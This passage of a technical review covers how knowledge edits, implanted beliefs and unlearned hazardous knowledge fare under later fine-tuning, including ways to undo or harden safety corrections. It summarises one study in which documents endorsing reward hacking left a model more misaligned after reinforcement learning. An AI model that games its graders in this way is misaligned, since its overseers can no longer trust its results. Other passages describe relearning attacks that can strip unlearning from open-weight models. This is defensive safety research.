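Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-tuned LLMs*, tested how fine-tuning affects edited facts in 232 configurations. They edited 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts, mostly with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which compute changes to a few feed-forward matrices. They then fine-tuned the models on 170,000 examples from eight sets of commonsense questions. Some runs trained all the weights (full fine-tuning), while others used LoRA or DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

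### Counting the edits that survive

Edit success is the share of edited prompts for which the model gives the new answer. On CounterFact, the new answer only has to be more probable than the original one. On zsRE, it has to be the model's top answer, so an edit can't weaken as much before it counts as lost.

The edit flip ratio measures how many successful edits stop working after fine-tuning. Suppose 900 of 1,000 edits succeed at first. After fine-tuning, 90 of those 900 fail, while 40 of the 100 that had failed now succeed. Edit success falls only from 90% to 85%, but the flip ratio is 90/900, or 10%. (The paper's formula divides by all 1,000 edits, which would give 9%, although its text describes the first version.)

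The published flip ratios are hard to use because some conflict with the edit success figures. If every edit succeeds at first, fine-tuning can't turn any failures into successes, so the flip ratio must equal the drop in edit success. With 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, LoRA lowered edit success from 100% to 99%, but the reported flip ratio is 8.12%. Some zsRE figures have the opposite problem, with a flip ratio of 5.5% for a drop of 14.6 points. The flip ratio formula uses CounterFact's easier criterion for success, which might explain the zsRE mismatch but not the CounterFact one. Edit success is therefore the better guide to these results.

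### From no loss to almost complete loss

After 1,000 MEMIT edits on zsRE, full fine-tuning reduced GPT-J's edit success only slightly, from 99.10% to 98.74%. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on the same dataset, LoRA fine-tuning reduced Llama 2's edit success from 93.23% to 50.45%.

Even that understates the loss, because Llama 2 gives the required answer to 45.6% of the zsRE questions without any editing and to 46.9% after LoRA training alone. LoRA therefore removed more than 90% of the gain from editing.

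The table shows edit success in percent for 1,000 edits. Each cell in the last two columns gives the figure right after editing, then after LoRA, then after full fine-tuning.

| Model and dataset | Never edited, after LoRA | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zsRE | 23.4 | 99.1 / 84.5 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 84.7 / 99.0 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 15.0 | 100.0 / 99.0 / 99.9 | 98.4 / 99.7 / 98.0 |
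| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 32.7 | 77.9 / 43.5 / 81.2 | 93.1 / 54.5 / 24.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 20.1 | 93.4 / 78.4 / 92.6 | 100.0 / 89.3 / 21.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, zsRE | 46.9 | 51.4 / 46.5 / 10.2 | 93.2 / 50.5 / 24.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 11.4 | 100.0 / 94.0 / 47.6 | 99.1 / 52.4 / 48.6 |

The paper's main table repeats Llama 2's zsRE results for MEMIT where the CounterFact results should be, so the CounterFact figures here come from the detailed results in the appendix. Another table appears to swap LoRA and DoRA, so it isn't reliable for judging which of them removes more edits. LoRA and DoRA usually give similar results.

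Full fine-tuning caused the smallest loss of edits on GPT-J and the largest on Llama 2. It may have preserved GPT-J's edits because it changed the model's behavior less than LoRA did. Without any edits, GPT-J averaged 37% on the eight commonsense tasks after full fine-tuning and 64% after LoRA. On Llama 2, full fine-tuning damaged the model more generally. Afterward, even a copy with no edits preferred CounterFact's false answers 45% of the time, which is close to chance, so the 48% in the table is not evidence that half the edits survived.

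Fine-tuning often lowered edit success more when the batch of edits was larger. In GPT-J edited with MEMIT on zsRE, LoRA fine-tuning lowered edit success by about 10 points after 100 edits, 15 points after 1,000 and 30 points after 10,000.

A smaller test used MEND, a trained network that converts fine-tuning gradients into edits. Fine-tuning with DoRA lowered MEND's edit success on zsRE by 17 to 19 points on all four models tested. On CounterFact, MEND had almost no success even before this fine-tuning.

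The content of the later training also seems to matter. Cheng and colleagues repeated six runs with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require factual knowledge. Four of the six have baselines that match the main results. In three of those four, edit success was 5 to 14 points lower after HotpotQA than after the commonsense training, and in the fourth it was near 100% after both. Training on facts may overwrite more edits, but Cheng and colleagues note that their settings may also have been poorly suited to HotpotQA.

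The edits also affected what the models could learn later. In 122 of 144 comparisons, an edited model did worse on the commonsense tasks after fine-tuning than an unedited one. Many of these differences may be noise, since scores also varied by several points between training runs. But in the worst case, AlphaEdit edits reduced Llama 2's average score after LoRA from 79.9% to 36.1%.

### Whether AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile

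Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's. They suggest the cause may be AlphaEdit's projection, which confines each edit to directions that stored knowledge hardly uses.

The Space Needle example shows how that could happen. An edit of this kind put a weight of −4 on an input that was 0.5 for the Space Needle and zero for the old keys, which changed the output from 1 (Seattle) to −1 (Paris). If later training of earlier layers lowers that input to 0.2, the output rises to 0.2, which means Seattle again. The ordinary rank-one edit used weights of 0.6 and −1.6 on two inputs of 1. Lowering the second input by the same 0.3 gives an output of −0.52, which still means Paris. An edit that relies on a large weight and a small input is more sensitive to such shifts.

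But the projection could also protect an edit. With plain gradient descent, the change to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. If the inputs from the fine-tuning texts have little component along the edited direction, as AlphaEdit assumes of ordinary text, training will barely change the edited weight. Cheng and colleagues did not test which effect is larger. A direct test would run AlphaEdit with and without its projection and then apply the same fine-tuning to both edited models.

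MEMIT's advantage over AlphaEdit after fine-tuning is also inconsistent. The clearest support for it is Llama 2 on CounterFact, where success after LoRA was 94.0% for MEMIT and 52.4% for AlphaEdit. On zsRE, MEMIT had raised Llama 2's success only from 45.6% to 51.4%, so LoRA had little improvement to undo. On GPT-J, the two editors did equally well after LoRA with 1,000 edits, and on GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit lost less than MEMIT on CounterFact.

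Some of the full fine-tuning runs on GPT-2 XL may have started from the wrong model, because the result for 100 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE is identical, on all three measures, to the result for a model that was never edited. The huge apparent difference between the methods in these runs, with almost all of MEMIT's edits surviving and almost none of AlphaEdit's, may therefore not be real.

### What replaces a lost edit

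Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily restore the original answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit changed a person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. In their examples, the edits that lasted tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano". Fine-tuning could also make a failed edit take effect. A model edited to give English as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward.

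Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tracked an edited fact during fine-tuning. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL output that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, then fine-tuned it on ordinary web text. The probability of "Apple" fell from 99.2% to 29.7% after 0.4 passes through the data and to 4.9% after 1.2 passes. By the end, the top answer was "Intel", at 24.7%, and "Microsoft" was not among the top three.

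Wen and Zhang had removed texts containing key words from the prompts and the true answers, so the web text did not teach the model the old fact again. The pattern suggests that ROME had suppressed the original association, and that fine-tuning then weakened the new one without repairing the original. Trying to remove a malicious edit by ordinary fine-tuning may therefore produce a different wrong answer.

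### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

Fine-tuning normally causes some forgetting, so Wen and Zhang compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining. They chose both sets from statements the model originally completed correctly and with some confidence. A fact counted as retained if the first meaningful word of the model's answer was the correct word or, for an edited fact, the new word.

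They edited GPT-2 XL with four methods. ROME, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which trains a network to compute edits, each changed one fact at a time, while MEMIT changed ten at once. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, factual statements, film-review classification or instructions with answers. For each task, they stopped training when the model reached a fixed score, so all the edited models learned the task about equally well. Cheng and colleagues did not control for this in their comparison.

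Edited facts generally survived later fine-tuning less often than pretrained ones. Wen and Zhang found the same with Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned only on instructions. The model retained 37.4% of ROME's edits, 63.4% of the facts trained into one layer and 81.5% of MALMEN's edits, compared with 82% to 83% of pretrained facts in all three cases.

MALMEN's edits were not quite as durable as those figures suggest. Editing the model had already lowered retention of pretrained facts to about 80%, while retention of edited facts started at 100%. Fine-tuning then removed almost a fifth of MALMEN's edits but very few pretrained facts.

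Comparing one-layer fine-tuning with ROME is the closest we can come here to comparing the data and weight routes. Both methods started from the same facts and changed a single early layer, but the fine-tuning lost far fewer facts in Llama 3. Which method's edits last better depends on the later training, though. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on factual statements in the same format as the edits, ROME's edits lasted best. They suggest that ROME ties a fact to that format, so training on other kinds of text is more likely to disrupt it.

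Wen and Zhang attribute the durability of pretrained facts to the pretraining text expressing them in many ways, whereas an edit typically uses one phrasing and changes a few layers. That is plausible, but the edited facts were also false, and they may have been less durable because they contradicted related things the model had learned. To separate these explanations, researchers could edit in true facts that the model doesn't yet know, or teach it false ones through varied text.

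### Freezing layers to protect an edit

In the version of their paper published at the KDD conference in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that training only the unedited layers removes more edits than training all the layers. Earlier versions reported the reverse, that training only the unedited layers helps preserve edits. That would be expected if later training destroys an edit by changing the edited weights, since freezing those layers should then preserve it.

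The detailed figures don't clearly support either conclusion. In one test, GPT-J had a 99.1% success rate after 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE. Training all the layers with DoRA lowered this to 89.9%, training only the unedited layers lowered it to 86.4%, and training only the edited layers lowered it to 95.8%. The first two results differ by only three or four edits.

The preprint's table for the same test on Llama 2 seems to mix two models, because its figures for training all the layers match the main results for GPT-2 XL. With Llama 2's own all-layer figures from the main results, success after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits is 56.9% when all the layers are trained, 60.3% when only the unedited layers are trained and 57.8% when only the edited ones are. After 100 edits, the figures are 61%, 72% and 66%. If this reading is right, freezing the edited layers helped Llama 2 somewhat.

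Llama 2 lost about 40% of its 1,000 edits during fine-tuning even though the edited weights were frozen. Changes in other layers must have altered either the activations that reach the edit or how the model uses the edit's output. The brevity edit in SOLAR also stopped working even though it was still in the weights.

Wen and Zhang had more success by freezing more of the network. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, then trained only the layers after the 10th, 20th, 30th or 40th. Because everything up to the edited layer was frozen, the edit kept receiving the same key and returning the same value. Training could still change how later layers used that value, but edited facts lasted better when fewer layers were trainable. When only the layers after the 40th could change, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. Cheng and colleagues left the layers before the edit trainable,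 which may be one reason their freezing helped less.

In another test, Wen and Zhang edited layer 10 and trained five consecutive layers at a time. Retention was lowest when the five layers were centered on layer 10. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the GPT-J result, where training only the edited layers did the least harm, because Cheng and colleagues compared six edited layers with all the remaining ones, a much larger group, while Wen and Zhang kept the number of trained layers the same.

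Freezing layers limits what the model can learn, and training took longer to reach the same score when fewer layers could change. Wen and Zhang tested freezing only on single edits. It offers no protection if a developer has already spread edits across every layer.

### Facts implanted by documents

No published study seems to have directly compared how well facts implanted by documents and facts implanted by edits survive the same later fine-tuning.

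Documents may do better because they state a fact in many contexts, which Wen and Zhang credit for the durability of pretrained facts. Slocum and colleagues found that documents implant a fact much more effectively when they state it directly and agree with one another, while realism and the apparent credibility of the source matter much less. But these results concern how strongly a model believes the fact right after training, which may not predict how long the belief lasts.

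Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show that a belief can pass such tests and still fail to shape later training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) as acceptable. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. They hoped it would then learn to exploit such flaws without becoming generally misaligned, as it does with inoculation prompting. Instead, after reinforcement learning on coding problems that rewarded cheating, it was more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

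Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views influenced what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer later training when they create a new association, but not reliably when they have to override an old one. If facts behave the same way, it would be harder to make an edit last when it replaces a known fact than when it adds a new one. Jose and Stastny also cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of alignment training on documents often did not last through further training.

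Side effects can also survive further training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports that training a finished chat model on documents about invented companies and products made it more likely to treat unrelated fictional things as real. Qwen3-14B's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, exists rose from 3% to 53%. When the researchers instead trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting weight change to the chat model, the probability rose only to 18%. For made-up names, the gap between the two methods was 30 to 46 points before further training that taught the models to hide certain habits, and 10 to 35 points afterward.

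Adding the weight change afterward also makes durability less important. In tests on the OLMo 3 models, researchers could train the change once and add it to the versions from each later stage of training. A developer could similarly repeat an edit after every round of fine-tuning, but would have to check each time that it still works and hasn't harmed what the model just learned.

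## Hazardous knowledge kept out of the data or removed afterwards

Later training can weaken a correction by accident, and people can also use it to undo one on purpose. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can fine-tune it on a subject the developer didn't want it to know, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. The developer can't recall the copies to repair them, so the correction has to last without further work.

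A developer can keep a hazardous subject out of the training data, or train the model on everything and suppress the subject afterwards. This suppression is called unlearning, and it usually works through the training objective. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that developers still need unlearning even though they can filter the data, because hazardous knowledge can also enter when other people fine-tune the model, and because filtering out a concept removes its benign uses too.

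Researchers test how durable a correction is by fine-tuning the corrected model on the missing subject and measuring how much text it needs to match an uncorrected model. Most of them use harmless stand-ins for the hazardous subject, such as medicine or the Korean language.

### Filtering documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

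1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents, about 8% of the total, and removes those it judges to be about the subject.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document that the blocklist flags.

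The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. To measure the models' knowledge of the removed subject, O'Brien and colleagues started with WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of related but harmless facts. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the models rated each answer without the other options present. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

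"Deep Ignorance" compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains LoRA matrices on the finished model. Its objective makes the activations for harmful text perpendicular to what they were before, and keeps the activations for harmless text the same. Before any further training, the two methods suppressed knowledge of the hazardous subject about equally well. The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that subject, more than ten times as much as the models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, much as unrelated training erodes edited facts, but it didn't change the filtered models' knowledge.

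Filtering the training data only affects what the weights contain. When a prompt included a passage with the answer, models trained on filtered data used it, while circuit breaking mostly prevented them from doing so. The two methods therefore work better together, although no combination withstood every test.

Filtering may also work only for knowledge. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this difference arises because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge.

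### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of useful text and still lets some unwanted material through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a web corpus while keeping biology. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens, so many of the documents that weren't flagged contained them too.

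To label single tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features that can be described in words. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with neighboring tokens, and trained a small classifier on these labels. They then filtered in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the loss ignores its predictions of them. With token removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model can't read it either. (Loss masking leaves the text alone and drops terms from the loss, so it could equally count as a change to the objective.)

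After token removal, the largest models (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, they matched unfiltered models trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects, though stricter filters made smaller models worse at everything.

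Token removal also made refusal training work better. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Scrambling the subject after training

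Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the objective after pretraining. Let h(x) be the activations of the model being trained at a middle layer, and h₀(x) those of the original model. For text f about the unwanted subject and other text r, RMU minimizes

‖h(f) − cu‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²,

where u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how strongly to protect other subjects. The first term replaces the internal representation of the subject with a meaningless vector. The second, like activation consistency training, holds the model's activations to a fixed target. In the experiments described here, only the feed-forward weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it change.

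Rathi and Radford applied RMU to unfiltered models, then fine-tuned them on medical text until they predicted it as well as the original model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times fewer tokens than after token removal, 3 times fewer than after loss masking and 1.5 times fewer than after document filtering. Before fine-tuning, RMU had looked like the strongest correction, with a medical loss three times as high as after token removal, but most of that loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

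Filtering acts before the knowledge forms and affects the training of every layer, while RMU acts afterwards and changes only three layers. Because of these differences, comparing the two doesn't show that changing the data lasts longer than changing the objective. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) distinguishes recovering knowledge that a model once had from acquiring it for the first time. Relearning after RMU is recovery, whereas a well-filtered model has to learn most of the subject from scratch.

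The amount of text kept out matters too. Token removal and document filtering both change the data from the start of training, yet relearning took almost nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering. The gap between document filtering and RMU was much smaller.

Rathi and Radford found that, in models of up to 521 million parameters, starting to mask the loss on medical text 40% of the way through pretraining was about ten times less effective than starting at the beginning. A late start also lets the model learn from more medical text, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

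O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents with incorrect biology into the last phase of pretraining, hoping to make it harder for the filtered models to relearn the removed knowledge. The documents slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised scores on the removed subject. The researchers suspect that rewriting documents one by one didn't give the models a coherent false account. That fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that documents implant a false fact better when they agree with one another.

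### Suppression during pretraining

To separate route from timing, someone has to change the objective early. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medicine as the unwanted subject and models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They first removed the most medical documents, making up 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent is gradient descent with the sign reversed:

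θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L is the usual loss on a batch of medical text, η is the current learning rate and c is the strength, usually 5. Each such step makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and the ordinary steps in between maintain its other abilities. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

The first figure in each cell is how many million tokens of medical research papers the model had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The second figure measures a side effect, the increase in loss on the correct answers to biology questions before relearning.

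| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 / 0.49 | 0.16 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.96 | 0.39 / 1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.61 | 0.17 / 0.78 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 / 0.40 | 0.18 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 1.01 | 1.58 / 0.70 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 1.01 | 0.15 / 1.13 | 2.09 / 0.59 |

DETER more than doubled the fine-tuning needed at every size, compared with both filtering alone and RMU. For the largest model, it needed 20 times as much as filtering and 14 times as much as RMU. The increase in loss on general text was small for both methods, at most 0.04 for DETER and 0.06 for RMU. In the two larger models, DETER also did less harm to biology than RMU or token filtering, though still more than document filtering alone. (For the largest model, Glarou and Jaggi used a lower strength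 of 3 and a stricter token filter.)

Token filtering has a much smaller advantage over document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment than in Rathi and Radford's. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi set their document filter to catch 99% of medical documents, even though more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. Few medical documents got through, which left less room for token filtering to do better.

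### How well the experiment isolates timing

Glarou and Jaggi made the comparison fair to RMU by applying it to the filtered model and having it process as many medical tokens as DETER. They searched over RMU's settings and chose those that made relearning slowest, even where these damaged general text prediction more than DETER did. For each model, they also used the fine-tuning settings that led to the fastest relearning. Changing RMU's optimizer didn't help.

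RMU and DETER still have different objectives. In the closest comparison, at 521 million parameters, gradient ascent on the same medical documents after pretraining raised the fine-tuning needed by only about 5% over filtering alone, whereas gradient ascent during pretraining raised it 13.5-fold. The loss on medical text and the documents were the same in both cases, so the route can't explain the difference.

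However, the comparison varied more than the timing of the suppression. After pretraining there are no ordinary training steps to repair damage to other abilities, so Glarou and Jaggi used a KL penalty to protect them. With this penalty, gradient ascent raised the loss on medical papers by only 0.47 before general performance suffered, compared with 11.1 for DETER. Part of the advantage of acting early may therefore come from alternating suppression with a lot of ordinary training. Continuing to pretrain the finished model with the same suppression steps added could test this.

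The higher starting loss doesn't explain DETER's durability by itself. Optimizers maintain running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for the ordinary and the suppression steps. In a version of the 113-million-parameter model with shared averages, the loss rose by 11.0 on medical papers and 25.6 on biology papers, compared with 0.5 and 0.6 with separate averages. Relearning was no slower despite the higher loss. RMU's high initial loss in Rathi and Radford's experiment was just as misleading about durability.

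Starting suppression earlier isn't always better. When Glarou and Jaggi delayed it until 60% of the way through pretraining, with the same number of suppression steps, relearning took longer at all three model sizes tested. At 521 million parameters, relearning took 16 times as much text as it did after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when suppression started at the beginning. But the late start did more harm to knowledge of biology.

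This is consistent with the finding that late filtering works badly, because DETER's document filter operates from the first step, so delaying suppression exposes the model to very little extra medical text. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in pretraining hasn't yet separated medicine from related subjects, so gradient ascent damages features used for both. In their smallest model, suppression alone also made relearning harder, but combining it with filtering gave a much better balance between durability and general performance.

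Matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers is easier than matching its knowledge of medicine. When the corrected models with 521 million parameters matched that loss, they were all still clearly worse than the unfiltered model at predicting correct answers to medical questions. Their loss on those answers was higher by about 1.5 after filtering, 1.6 after RMU and 2.3 after DETER. With more fine-tuning, DETER's advantage over token filtering on these questions disappeared in both of the larger models.

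The amounts of text are also small in absolute terms. Even the 2.09 million tokens for the largest DETER model are only 0.01% of its pretraining data. This token count isn't comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a larger model, another subject and a test of factual knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, and they note that their results may not extend to larger models or truly hazardous subjects.

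### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Unlearning after pretraining is easily undone, and the reason may be that the model's weights retain traces of the removed knowledge even when its answers no longer show it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

They trained a small language model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. The English-only model served as the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained two students to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the English-only model almost perfectly.

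When the researchers fine-tuned the students on Korean for 500 steps, the student with the old weights relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result. The students had the same objective, the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

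A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It outputs abx for an input x, and ab = 4 represents knowledge of the subject. The original model has a = 2 and b = 2. Unlearning sets b to zero, so the output is always zero. A fresh model with a = 0.1 and b = 0 has the same output. If we then train both on the subject with the loss ½(ab − 4)², the gradient on b at first has size 4a, so b grows at a rate of 4a and the product ab at a rate of 4a², which is 16 in the unlearned model and 0.04 in the fresh one. The unlearned model starts to recover 400 times as fast because a still has its value from the original training.

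No test of the two models' outputs could reveal this difference. An objective defined only on outputs can't remove it either, because the loss is already zero. In a large network, the counterpart of *a* would be features in some layers that remain useful for the subject after unlearning disconnects them from the output.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the ideal teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They used RMU and two methods that change the outputs, and trained a randomly initialized student to imitate each unlearned model. The students relearned substantially more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on the teacher. In arithmetic, the model unlearned with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the other problems. The model unlearned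 with one of the output methods scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better.

The student learns after the teacher has acquired and suppressed the subject, so the correction comes late, but the student's own weights have never held the knowledge. Timing therefore seems to matter because of what a particular set of weights has already learned. That can't be the whole explanation, because medicine was harder to acquire after DETER than it was for a filtered model trained on almost none of it. Glarou and Jaggi haven't yet examined what suppression changes inside the network.

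Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly. Their method, UNDO, replaces the unlearned weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to erase. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. A higher α makes the removal more durable but requires more training to restore the other abilities. In the two-weight model, α = 0.6 without noise shrinks a from 2 to 0.8, which makes the initial recovery about six times slower.

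At its strongest setting, UNDO made removal as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, and it used 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. On the finished model Gemma 2 2B, it made the removal of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge more durable but lowered MMLU scores by nearly 5 points on average. Some other methods balanced durability and MMLU scores similarly on that model. The researchers think this result came from too little training after the damage, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original corpus.

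### Weights that a developer can delete

During pretraining, a developer could confine knowledge of a subject to certain weights and later delete those weights. This would correct the model through its weights, but the developer would have to prepare for it before the model learned the subject. One method, SGTM, lets text about the subject update only designated weights. Glarou and Jaggi report that the removal is hard to reverse by fine-tuning on the subject, and that SGTM sometimes works better than filtering the data when the labels contain errors.

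A similar design for image generators shows that filtering can have drawbacks. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) treated 131 dog-related classes of ImageNet as allowed and the other 869 as forbidden. Their model has shared weights for things like lighting and background, and separate attention weights for the forbidden classes. The developer detaches these separate weights after training.

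With one architecture, a model trained only on the allowed pictures drew allowed classes correctly on request 79% of the time, compared with 83% for a model trained on all the pictures and 91% for the one with detached weights. The model trained on all the pictures also drew forbidden classes on request 56% of the time, while the other two almost never did. With a second architecture, the three models scored within two points of one another on allowed classes, so the benefit of learning from the forbidden pictures differed between the two architectures.
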